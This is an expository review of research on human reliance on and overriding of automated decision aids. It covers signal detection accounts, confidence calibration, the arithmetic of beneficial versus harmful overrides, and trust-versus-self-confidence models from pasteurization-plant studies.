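# Self-Confidence and Metacognitive Sensitivity in Overriding Automated Aids

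## What overriding an automated aid requires of a person

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation or can take over a task the person could also do unaided. Examples include bag-screening software at airports and alarms in hospitals and chemical plants. In most such settings, a person can overrule the aid. Overruling it improves the outcome only when the person is right and the aid is wrong, so the value of being able to do so depends partly on how well people recognise those cases.

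An inspector on a production line separates faulty parts from intact ones. A screen shows "pass" or "reject" for each part, but she also looks at the part herself and makes the final decision. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, built a laboratory version of this job. Participants saw pictures of vertical bars that represented products, and they clicked a button to sort each product out or let it pass. The bars' lengths came from one range for intact products and from an overlapping range for faulty ones, and half of the products were faulty. One second after each picture appeared, a red "Sort out" cue or a green "Pass" cue came up beneath it. The cues were right 90 percent of the time for some participants and 70 percent for others. The researchers adjusted the pictures so that an unaided person would be right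 about 80 percent of the time. If the inspector had the better aid, she would judge 80 parts in 100 correctly on her own, and the aid would judge 90 correctly.

The screen shows the aid's recommendation. If it shows "reject" and the inspector passes the part anyway, she has overridden the aid. The override is beneficial if the part was intact and harmful if it was faulty. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct when the inspector and the aid work together, and it can be higher or lower than either's accuracy alone.

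A disagreement case is one in which the inspector's own judgment differs from the aid's recommendation. Whether a researcher can count such cases depends on when the recommendation appears. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants answered first, then saw the recommendation, then gave a final answer, so the data show both their initial judgment and whether they kept it. When the recommendation appears while the person is still looking, as on Wiczorek and Meyer's screen, the data contain only the final decision. Overrides are still visible, but an inspector who thought "pass", saw "reject" and gave way is recorded the same way as one who had meant to reject the part all along. Some workplaces also let the person hand a case to the aid without first seeing its answer, which is called delegation.

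### Signal detection

Signal detection theory, a formal method from the 1940s, offers a simple explanation of the inspector's mistakes. Suppose that faulty parts tend to be longer than intact ones and that she can judge them only by length. Parts of each kind vary in length, and she perceives length with some error. A plot of the perceived lengths would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves, one for intact parts and one for faulty parts. A part whose perceived length falls in the overlap could belong to either group, so she will misjudge some of these parts however careful she is.

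Two quantities, task sensitivity and the criterion, describe her performance. Task sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and she can only guess. With equal numbers of faulty and intact parts and no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 1.05 gives about 70 percent correct answers, 1.68 gives 80 percent and 2.6 gives 90 percent. Wiczorek and Meyer used these three values for their weaker aid, their target for the unaided person and their stronger aid, respectively. The criterion is the cut-off above which she calls a part faulty. If she lowers it, she catches more faulty parts but also throws away more intact ones.

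Sensitivity follows from two observable proportions, the share of faulty parts that she rejects (the hit rate, H) and the share of intact parts that she rejects (the false alarm rate, F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. An inspector who rejects 80 percent of faulty parts and 20 percent of intact ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. A more suspicious colleague who rejects 90 percent of faulty parts and about 35 percent of intact ones has almost the same d′, although she gets slightly fewer parts right overall. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer d′ to a plain percentage of correct answers for this reason. The percentage mixes the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart with a bias toward one answer, while d′ separates them if the two curves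 are normal and equally wide.

The aid is also a detector with its own d′ and criterion, and its recommendation is evidence that should move the inspector's cut-off. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work through an example in which the person and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and a missed fault is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a scale where zero is midway between the two curves, the person's best cut-off without an aid is −0.693, toward the intact side because misses are worse. The best cut-off drops to −1.321 if the aid signals a fault and rises to 0.313 if it does not.

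By these figures, the inspector should follow the aid when the perceived length falls between −1.321 and 0.313. Above 0.313 she should reject the part even if the screen shows "pass", and below −1.321 she should pass it even if the screen shows "reject". A more accurate aid widens the range in which she should follow it. That range would cover all lengths if the aid were perfect and disappear if it were worthless. It narrows as her own sensitivity increases. The calculation assumes that her information and the aid's are unrelated once one knows whether the part is faulty. Meyer and Kuchar caution that in practice the two often overlap, in which case the person has less to add.

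To follow this policy, the inspector needs both a verdict on each part and some sense of how likely that verdict is to be correct, which depends on how far the part lies from her cut-off.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in oneself

Deciding that a part is faulty is a type 1 judgment, and thinking "I am probably right about this part" is a type 2 judgment, which is a judgment about the first one. Psychologists use the word metacognition for the wider capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, describe confidence in one's own performance as "a judging of one's own judgment" and borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Someone looks at nine lines on a screen and judges the one on the left to be the longest, while also judging that there is a significant chance that this first judgment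 is mistaken.

Case confidence is a person's stated certainty that one particular answer is correct. Suppose an inspector rejects two parts that the automated aid passes, and she is nearly certain about the first but barely persuaded about the second. That difference is a good reason to override the aid on the first part and defer to it on the second only if she tends to be more certain when she is right than when she is wrong. Researchers call this property metacognitive sensitivity or confidence discrimination. It is separate from her general level of confidence. An inspector who never claims to be more than 65 percent sure, but gives her higher figures mostly to the parts she has judged correctly, can use her confidence to decide when to override the aid. An inspector who claims to be 90 percent sure after every part, right or wrong, cannot, regardless of which of them is better at inspecting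 parts.

In research on automation, self-confidence means a person's belief in their own ability at a task, which is more general than confidence in a single decision. Holland and colleagues measured it every ten trials by asking participants how far they agreed with the statement "I am confident in my abilities to perform this task". Wiczorek and Meyer asked participants, after a block of 60 unaided decisions and again after 200 aided ones, how confident they had been in their decisions during that block. Although the question was about decisions, each answer was a single number for the whole block, so it is a measure of self-confidence. Katyal and Fleming make the same distinction between local confidence, which concerns one instance of a task, and global confidence, which covers performance over a longer period. The two influence each other. In their example, a student who feels sure of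 one answer raises her estimate of how the whole exam went, and also of her academic aptitude.

A person's case confidence cannot be inferred from their self-confidence. An inspector who rates herself four out of five at the end of a shift may have felt about equally sure of every part, or may have been certain of most and very unsure of the rest. Because the rating is the same for every part, she can use it at most to decide how often to prefer her own judgment, not on which parts to do so.

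### Trust and reliance

Trust in an aid is similarly distinct from reliance on it. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which much later work draws on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as a behaviour. The inspector trusts the aid to the extent that she expects it to perform well, and relies on it to the extent that she follows its recommendations.

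People tend to rely on automation they trust, but Lee and See list several factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's self-confidence also matter. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as an inspector might when the belt moves too fast for her to examine each part. Because trust and reliance can differ, they need to be measured differently. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, distinguish a person's perception of how trustworthy a system is, the attitude of trust itself, and the trusting behaviour that may follow. Researchers usually measure the first two with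 questionnaires, but they need a record of what people did to measure the third.

Studies use different terms for that behaviour. In research on alarms, compliance often means acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance means not acting when it doesn't. Wiczorek and Meyer follow this usage, so an inspector complies with "Sort out" and relies on "Pass". Holland and colleagues use dependence to mean switching from one's own first answer to the aid's. Raees and Papangelis use reliance more broadly, to mean accepting advice of any kind. They call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, so a harmful override is a case of under-reliance.

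A high rate of acceptance is therefore weak evidence that someone is using an aid well. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person who accepts every recommendation from an accurate system will score well without exercising any judgment. A person can also have well-founded trust in an aid without knowing when to override it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, so an inspector has calibrated trust if her aid is right nine times in ten and she expects it to be. She may still have no idea which recommendation in the ten is wrong. More specific trust would help somewhat. She might learn, for instance, that the aid does badly on parts of a certain shape, but she still wouldn't know which of its recommendations about those parts were wrong.

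### The limits of a general rule

The inspector would make 90 correct decisions in 100 by always following the aid and 80 by always trusting herself, so if those are her only options, she should follow the aid. But an aid that is better on average can still be wrong about parts that she would have judged correctly. If her mistakes and the aid's are unrelated, then out of 100 parts, both will be right on about 72 and both wrong on about 2. The aid alone will be right on about 18, and she alone on about 8. Because there are only two possible answers, these 26 parts are the ones on which they disagree. She gets the 8 wrong if she always follows the aid and the 18 wrong if she always trusts herself.

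No real inspector could pick out the 8 beneficial overrides without error, and each harmful override she makes, out of a possible 18, cancels a beneficial one. Whether she should override the aid at all therefore depends on how well she chooses. It also depends on how often she and the aid are wrong about the same parts. If she were wrong about every part the aid gets wrong, no override would help, and she would lose nothing by following the aid.

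*Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 paper, divides cases in the same way and treats taking advice as a separate detection task, in which the person has to detect a correct recommendation instead of a faulty part. Accepting the aid's answer when one's own was wrong counts as a hit, and accepting it when one's own was right counts as a false alarm. People can differ in how well they do this second task and in whether they lean toward accepting or rejecting advice, just as an inspector can lean toward "faulty". In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection to people whose job is to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. Legislation in many countries now calls for this kind of supervision in high-risk uses of AI.

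The information for this second task can come from the aid or from the person. Some aids display a confidence score with each recommendation, and Li and Steyvers (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that the value of such an aid depends both on how often it is right and on how well its scores separate its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The inspector's screen shows only "pass" or "reject", with no confidence score. Unless she knows the aid's particular weaknesses, she has to rely mainly on her own confidence about the part to decide when to override it.

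## When selective overriding raises accuracy

The argument for letting a person overrule a more accurate aid has three premises: the person is sometimes right when the aid is wrong, the person's confidence distinguishes those cases from the rest, and the person acts on that confidence. Each premise is open to a different objection.

Good aids may leave very few mistakes to correct. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) note in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* that many of the best facial recognition algorithms exceed 99.9 percent accuracy on standard sets of high-quality photographs, while the average person errs 10 to 30 percent of the time when comparing unfamiliar faces. A border officer using one of these algorithms on such photographs would see at most about one wrong recommendation in a thousand. Overriding has more room to help when algorithms are weaker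 or images are poorer.

Even when the aid makes mistakes, the person's confidence may not help identify them. Suppose an inspector is right about 70 percent of parts and her aid about 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. The aid's disagreement is then evidence against her answer. Let p be the probability, judged from the part alone, that she is right. After the aid disagrees, the odds in her favour are 0.2p to 0.8(1 − p), which are better than even only if p is above 80 percent. Overriding the aid therefore raises accuracy only if some of her answers exceed that threshold and she can tell which ones. If every part were equally hard for her, each answer would have a 70 percent chance of being right, and no override would be worth making.

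Confidence can also rise without a gain in accuracy. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction made people more accurate, but adding an explanation increased only their confidence, with no further gain in accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests that people's initial confidence may also influence whether they follow a prediction that conflicts with their own answer, but it does not show that confident people resist mainly the wrong predictions. Experiments in which people hand images to an aid without seeing its answer test more directly whether they know which images they are likely to get wrong.

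A person whose confidence is informative may still not act on it. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that operators tend to follow some of an aid's advice while also trying to contribute themselves, possibly because they see the arrangement as teamwork. An inspector might override the aid on a few parts to do her share, even though she knows she is unsure about them.

### The override identity

The effect of overriding on accuracy follows from simple bookkeeping, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out for decisions with two possible answers. A recommendation is either correct or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrides it. As shares of all cases:

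aid accuracy = correct recommendations followed + correct recommendations overridden

joint accuracy = correct recommendations followed + wrong recommendations overridden

The second line holds because, with only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong "pass" must choose "reject", which is right. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the change in accuracy equals the share of beneficial overrides minus the share of harmful ones. If q is the chance that the person is right when overriding, a share q of the overrides is beneficial and a share 1 − q is harmful. So:

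joint accuracy = aid accuracy + override rate × (2q − 1)

Overriding therefore raises accuracy when the person is right in more than half of the overrides, and lowers it when she is right in fewer than half. Her accuracy over all cases matters only through its effect on q.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an aid that is right in 7 cases out of 10. A person who always follows it gets 7 right, and one who always overrides it gets 3 right. Someone who overrides it three times can get 10, 8, 6 or 4 right, depending on how many of those overrides are correct. Different patterns of overriding can also produce the same accuracy. If an aid is right 80 percent of the time, a person who overrides a quarter of its recommendations and is right in 40 percent of those overrides ends up five percentage points less accurate than the aid. So does a person who overrides a tenth of them and is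 right in 25 percent of those overrides.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with help from an AI that was right about 8 of them. Some participants also saw the predicted financial outcomes of lending and of refusing. Those participants tended to follow the AI more often, particularly when it was wrong, so they seemed to give up beneficial overrides more readily than harmful ones.

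An override rate is informative on its own only when it is very high. If people override more than twice as often as the aid errs, most of their overrides must be harmful, even if they catch every error. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that appears to meet this condition. Students steering a simulated ship away from a collision followed an aid's advice 71 percent of the time, and the aid was 87 percent reliable. If both figures describe the same recommendations, the students overrode 29 of every 100 when only 13 were wrong, so at least 16 of the 29 overrides were harmful.

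Many of those overrides seem to have come from a rule of thumb. The students had learned a collision regulation that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. They followed 89 percent of the recommendations to turn right, but only 63 percent of those to turn left.

The identity assumes only two possible answers. With more than two, a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so the term 2q − 1 becomes q minus the chance that the aid was right in the overridden cases. Using accuracy as the measure also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a faulty part is twice as bad as discarding an intact one, changing "pass" to "reject" is worthwhile when the inspector has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, while changing "reject" to "pass" requires more than a two-in-three chance. The calculations below assume two answers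 and equally bad errors.

### A thousand parts

Suppose the inspector with 70 percent accuracy and the aid with 80 percent accuracy judge 1,000 parts, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 560 parts and both are wrong on 60. The aid alone is right on 240, and the inspector alone on 140. They disagree on 380 parts, and the inspector is right on about 37 percent of those, compared with 70 percent of all parts.

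If she never overrides the aid, she makes 800 correct decisions. If she overrides it at every disagreement, she makes 700, as she would alone. With perfect selection she would make 940, the most she could get by choosing between the two answers.

A real inspector will fall short of perfect selection. Let h be the share of the 140 parts on which she overrides the aid, correctly, and f the share of the 240 on which she overrides it although it is right. When she and the aid agree, she keeps the shared answer. The number of correct decisions is then:

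800 + 140h − 240f

Her overrides raise accuracy only if 140h is greater than 240f, so h must be more than 1.71 times f. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, h and f would both be one half and she would make 750 correct decisions. If she overrode the aid on 60 percent of the 140 parts and 30 percent of the 240, she would gain 84 correct decisions and lose 72, for a total of 812. Schoeffer and colleagues call such a result complementarity, meaning that decisions are better than they would be without a person. She achieves it even though she makes 72 harmful overrides and misses 56 errors she could have corrected.

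Researchers can measure h and f if they record the person's answer before showing the recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two such measures. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep a correct first answer against wrong advice, which is h. Relative AI-reliance is the share in which they give up a wrong first answer for correct advice, which is 1 − f. Researchers cannot measure reliance from cases in which the first answer and the advice agree.

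With an aid that is 95 percent accurate, only the aid is right on 285 parts, and only the inspector is right on 35. The ratio of h to f must now exceed 8.1 for overriding to raise accuracy, and even perfect selection would add only 35 correct decisions to the aid's 950. If the inspector overrides this aid at the same rates as the weaker one, with h at 60 percent and f at 30 percent, she gains 21 correct decisions and loses about 86. She therefore makes about 64 fewer correct decisions than the aid would alone, whereas the same rates gave her 12 more than the 80 percent aid.

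When errors are independent, the required ratio is the aid's odds of being right divided by the person's. An aid that is right 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and a person who is right 70 percent of the time has odds of 7 to 3, so the ratio is 1.71. For an algorithm that is right 99.9 percent of the time and a border officer who is right 80 percent of the time, the ratio is about 250. The officer could improve on that algorithm only by almost never overriding it when it is right.

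### Errors in common

Assuming that errors are independent often overstates how often the person is right when the aid is wrong. A smudged part, for example, may mislead both a camera and an inspector. In the table, their accuracies stay at 80 and 70 percent, and only the number of parts that both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | Only the aid right | Only the inspector right | Correct with perfect selection | h must exceed f by a factor of |
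|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 60 (independent errors) | 240 | 140 | 940 | 1.71 |
| 120 | 180 | 80 | 880 | 2.25 |
| 160 | 140 | 40 | 840 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 800 | no factor is enough |

Each additional shared error removes one part from the group where only the aid is right and one from the group where only the inspector is right. The second group is smaller, so it shrinks faster in proportion. With 160 shared errors, the inspector is right in only 22 percent of disagreements. With 200, she is wrong in every disagreement, because she makes all the aid's mistakes and 100 more.

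When a person and an aid give the same wrong answer, the error is hard for the person to notice because nothing prompts a second look. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people and decision aids should form a team only when their abilities complement each other. An inspector who can pick up a part and feel a crack would add more to a camera system than one who sees only the camera's picture, even if the two inspectors were equally accurate on their own.

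### Assisted people compared with the aid alone

Experiments have repeatedly found that people with an aid do better than they do alone but worse than the aid does by itself. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested this in three experiments with 113 participants in total. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in images where the mix was about 52 to 48. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that gave its answer before each image appeared. The researchers told them that the aid was right 93 percent of the time and that they could disagree with it. Participants learned after every trial whether they had been correct. The third experiment added points, with five for a correct answer and minus five for an error, so both kinds of error carried the same penalty.

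Hit and false alarm rates were similar across the experiments. If the two colours were equally common, these rates correspond to about 84 percent correct without the aid and 90 percent with it, compared with 93 percent for the aid alone. Bartlett and McCarley also compared participants with a rule under which either the person or the aid, whichever is more sensitive, makes every decision. Across the three experiments, participants' d′ was 0.54 higher with the aid than without it, but 0.29 lower than it would have been under that rule.

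The best possible use of the aid would not have raised accuracy much either. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study, gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the highest d′ that a person can reach with an aid that gives yes-or-no answers:

d′ (aided) ≈ √(d′ (person)² + d′ (aid)² − 0.3 × d′ (person) × d′ (aid))

A person with a d′ of 2 (84 percent correct) and an aid with a d′ of 3 could together reach a d′ of about 3.35, or roughly 95 percent correct. By this estimate, participants could have scored about two percentage points higher than the aid, but they scored about three points lower.

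Two accounts of this loss fitted the data about equally well. In the first, participants shifted their cut-off in favour of the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated cut-offs averaged −0.54 and 0.60 after the aid's two possible answers, whereas the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. Such a person is more likely to override the aid when she is confident, but she requires too little confidence to do so. In the second account, each participant gave way to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of confidence. Bartlett and McCarley think the cut-off account is more plausible, because the second account fitted best when those shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They did not ask for confidence ratings, and they suggest comparing how people use an aid when the signal is strong and when it is weak.

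In experiments 1 and 3, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, and the instructions explained that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Participants could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low, but they did no better than participants in experiment 2, who saw only the aid's answer.

Later benchmarking studies varied the quality of the aid. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, people worked with aids that were 60, 85 or 96 percent reliable. They did better with the two stronger aids but came closer to the best performance possible with each aid as reliability fell. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020) likewise reports nearly optimal performance with an aid close to chance and very inefficient performance with a highly reliable one.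 The thesis's explanation for the efficient performance with poor aids is that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended this to task difficulty. Its 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Performance with the aid was below optimal in every condition. It fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people have most reason to defer. The study attributes this partly to people's failure to depend more on the aid as it improves or as their own task gets harder. An inspector who keeps her old habits with an aid that is 95 percent accurate makes the same mistake, and she gets fewer decisions right than the aid would alone.

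That study compared people's performance with the best possible use of the aid, and a person can fall short of that standard while still outperforming the aid alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes both comparisons, with a benchmark that optimally combines the human's and the AI's information and a baseline that uses only one of them. The aid alone is the more direct comparison for deciding whether a person should have the power to override.

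Carragher and colleagues reanalysed face-matching data from 101 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with a simulated recognition system that was right in 82 of 84 cases, or 97.6 percent. With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 75.8 percent to 85.0 percent, more than 12 percentage points below the system's own accuracy. To fall that far below it, participants must have overridden at least one recommendation in eight on average, although fewer than one in forty was wrong.

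Tasks less like laboratory puzzles produce similar results. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people assisted by automation in a changing, simulated environment did better than people working alone but worse than the automation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which an aid partly offset the harm from time pressure, but people using it still did worse than the automation alone. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, attributes the pattern to operators' failure to recognise accurate recommendations.

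Some people do much better than these averages. In a further experiment, Carragher and colleagues gave 160 people a face-matching system that was 95 percent accurate. The average participant again did worse than the system, but a few reached 100 percent by correcting all of its errors without rejecting any of its correct decisions.

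## The theory that people weigh trust against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise automated industrial plants, proposed an early and influential explanation of why people prefer their own judgment to a machine's. In their account, operators use automatic control when their trust in the automatic controller exceeds their self-confidence in controlling the process by hand, and manual control otherwise.

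Bonnie Muir had already adapted theories of trust between people to machines. The three components of her model were the machine's predictability, its dependability, and the operator's faith in it. She and Moray expected trust to grow from predictability to dependability and finally to faith, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines* notes that their 1996 results suggested the reverse order. Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence in the machine lowered trust, even if it did not affect the system's overall performance. But a theory of trust alone cannot predict what operators will do, because someone who distrusts a machine may trust their own ability even less.

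### The pasteurization plant

Lee and Moray developed their theory using a simulated pasteurization plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first study, published in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

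Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, describe a later version of the plant, which processed orange juice. One pump fed in the juice and the other supplied steam. Operators had to produce as much juice as possible without burning or recycling it. Like a real plant, the simulation had time lags and feedback loops, so controlling it by hand took skill.

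Unlike the inspector, who accepts or rejects a recommendation, the plant's operator decides whether to control a pump manually or automatically for the next few minutes. This is closer to delegation than to overriding, and researchers measure it by the share of time spent in automatic control.

A faulty pump delivered more or less than the setting called for. According to Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, the average discrepancy was 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent. With a 30 percent fault, a pump set to 50 units would deliver around 35 or around 65. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings:

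trust now = 0.57 × trust last trial − 0.74 × (fault now − 0.40 × fault last trial) + 0.062 × (performance now − 0.21 × performance last trial)

Performance is a percentage of the best possible, and the four fault sizes are coded 1 to 4. If performance stays constant, a 30 percent fault (code 3) lowers trust by 2.2 points on the trial in which it begins. If the fault continues, the total loss reaches 2.6 points on the next trial and eventually levels off at about 3.1. Trust takes several trials to adjust fully because more than half of the previous rating carries over into the next one.

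The 1992 study suggested that operators chose between manual and automatic control by comparing trust with self-confidence. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which shares its title with Lee and Moray's 1994 article, tested this in the same kind of plant. Across four experiments, Lee collected ratings of both attitudes and recorded how operators divided the work. The second experiment found that trust and self-confidence together corresponded to operators' choices. A model that combined the two with individual biases accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. The third experiment found similar results with different faults. The fourth found that trust also affected monitoring, with operators checking automation more often when they did not trust it.

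### The 1994 equation

Raeth and Reising give the form of the 1994 model:

automatic use(t) = φ × automatic use(t − 1) + A₁ × [trust(t) − self-confidence(t)] + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t − 1 the one before. Automatic use is the share of the work that the operator gives to the automation. The first term carries over part of the previous trial's allocation, in an amount set by the weight φ. The second term expresses the theory's central claim: it raises automatic use when trust is higher than self-confidence and lowers it when trust is lower. Because both attitudes have the same weight, A₁, a one-point rise in trust has the same effect as a one-point fall in self-confidence. Raeth and Reising suggest that separate weights might work better, since the two may not always balance each other.

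The third term represents a person's general leaning toward manual or automatic control. Someone who dislikes automation may keep manual control even when trust and self-confidence are equal. In Lee's third experiment, the biases estimated from operators' behaviour corresponded to their general attitudes toward automation. The last term, a(t), represents random influences.

The term for past use reflects what Gao and Lee call inertia, the tendency of operators to stay in their current mode for a while after the reasons for using it have changed. If φ were 0.5 and a fault reduced the other terms to zero, an operator who had used automatic control all the time would use it for 50 percent of the next trial, 25 percent of the second and 12.5 percent of the third. This delay comes on top of the slow adjustment of trust. Raeth and Reising report that Lee and Moray used only the previous trial because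 adding earlier ones did not improve the fit.

Inertia also makes the evidence for the theory harder to interpret. If people rarely change modes, their last choice will predict their next one well, whatever their reasons for it. The whole model, including the last choice, explains 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance, so that range does not show how much the difference between trust and self-confidence contributes.

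### Abrupt switching

The equation produces gradual changes, but most operators spent the whole trial in either automatic or manual control. Gao and Lee reproduce this pattern with a model based on decision field theory, a mathematical account of how a preference builds up until it triggers a choice.

The model begins with the operator's beliefs about how capable the automation is and how capable they are themselves. These beliefs feed into trust and self-confidence, each of which moves only part of the way toward its new value at each step:

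trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n − 1) + s × believed capability of the automation + noise

The number n counts the steps. Self-confidence follows the same rule, but uses the operator's belief about their own capability instead of their belief about the automation. The parameter s sets the speed of adjustment, and Gao and Lee use 0.5, which had fitted the 1992 data well. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual only when preference falls below a threshold, −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ.

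The table shows an operator whose self-confidence stays at 0.7, with s at 0.5 and θ at 0.27, the value Gao and Lee settled on. It omits the noise and assumes the operator can always see the automation's true capability. A fault lasts two steps.

| Step | Automation's capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.30 | automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.10 | automatic |
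| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.30 | manual |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.00 | manual |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.85 | +0.15 | manual |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | +0.23 | manual |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.96 | +0.26 | manual |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.98 | +0.28 | automatic |

Trust changes gradually, but control changes only twice. At step 1, the operator trusts the automation less than herself but still uses it. From step 4 to step 6, she trusts it more than herself but does not use it. All four choices would be exceptions under a strict version of Lee and Moray's rule, but the threshold explains them.

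Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran the orange juice plant through faults in both automatic and manual control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in four conditions. In the condition with the 79 percent fit, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6 percent because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth. Setting the threshold to 0.7 reduced it to 4 percent because they almost never switched. These figures support the idea that people need a clear difference before they change modes. They are weaker evidence for the model as a whole, since Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for ones that fitted the same data.

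The simulations also produced an S-shaped relationship between preference and use. Gao and Lee fitted a curve to the simulations in which an operator with equal trust and self-confidence would use automatic control about 61 percent of the time. This rises to about 95 percent if trust is half a point higher than self-confidence, and falls to about 11 percent if it is half a point lower.

Whether the operator returns to automatic control after a repair depends on whether she can see how well the automation is working while she is in manual mode. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they do not accept its information, but a photocopier user has to use the automatic sorter to find out whether it works. In the table, the operator returned at step 7 because she could see that the automation had recovered. If she could judge it only while using it, her low opinion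 would persist after she switched to manual. In the model, such a belief drifts back toward its starting level, but at one of the settings that Gao and Lee tried, it closes only 2 percent of the gap per step. At that rate, she would stay in manual mode for more than 160 steps, although random fluctuations could bring her back sooner.

Gao and Lee use this to explain conflicting findings. In the 1992 study, trust did not recover fully after the pump improved, but in other experiments, including one by Victor Riley, people resumed using repaired automation without delay. Raeth and Reising, however, quote Riley as suggesting that a pilot who can do an automated task by hand will turn the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers, and they say his data support this.

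### Extensions to other tasks

Riley gave students and pilots a computer task that they could do themselves or hand to automation. In 1995 he reported that their self-confidence predicted whether they used the automation but did not match their competence. Some participants must therefore have kept the task, or handed it over, because they misjudged their own ability. His experiments also suggested that people rely less on automation when errors have worse consequences and the automation has already proved unreliable.

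Risk is hard to fit into the 1994 equation. In their simulation of combat pilots, Raeth and Reising assumed that danger lowers self-confidence, which makes a pilot hand over more work to the automation. They also assumed that danger limits how far trust can recover after a failure, which makes the pilot hand over less. The net effect depends on weights that they chose themselves rather than measured in pilots.

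In *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks*, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had participants supervise a simulated heating system and deal with faults such as leaks, with help from automation of varying reliability. Reliability affected participants' trust in the automation but not their self-confidence, as one would expect if the two are judgments about different things. A change in reliability therefore alters the comparison between trust and self-confidence only by changing trust.

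De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) applied the theory to route planning in *The effects of errors on system trust, self-confidence, and the allocation of control in route planning*. They varied how often the automatic planner made errors and how often participants' own planning failed, then let participants choose between automatic and manual planning on six trials. Frequent automation errors lowered trust. Frequent manual errors lowered self-confidence, but by less. The difference between participants' trust and self-confidence ratings strongly predicted how often they chose the automatic planner. Participants also tended to trust their own abilities more than the system's.

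Gao and Lee report the opposite leaning in the pasteurization plant, where operators tended to favour automatic control. This may be partly because trials in their data began in automatic mode, so operators had to switch deliberately to use manual control. A leaning found in one task may not carry over to another.

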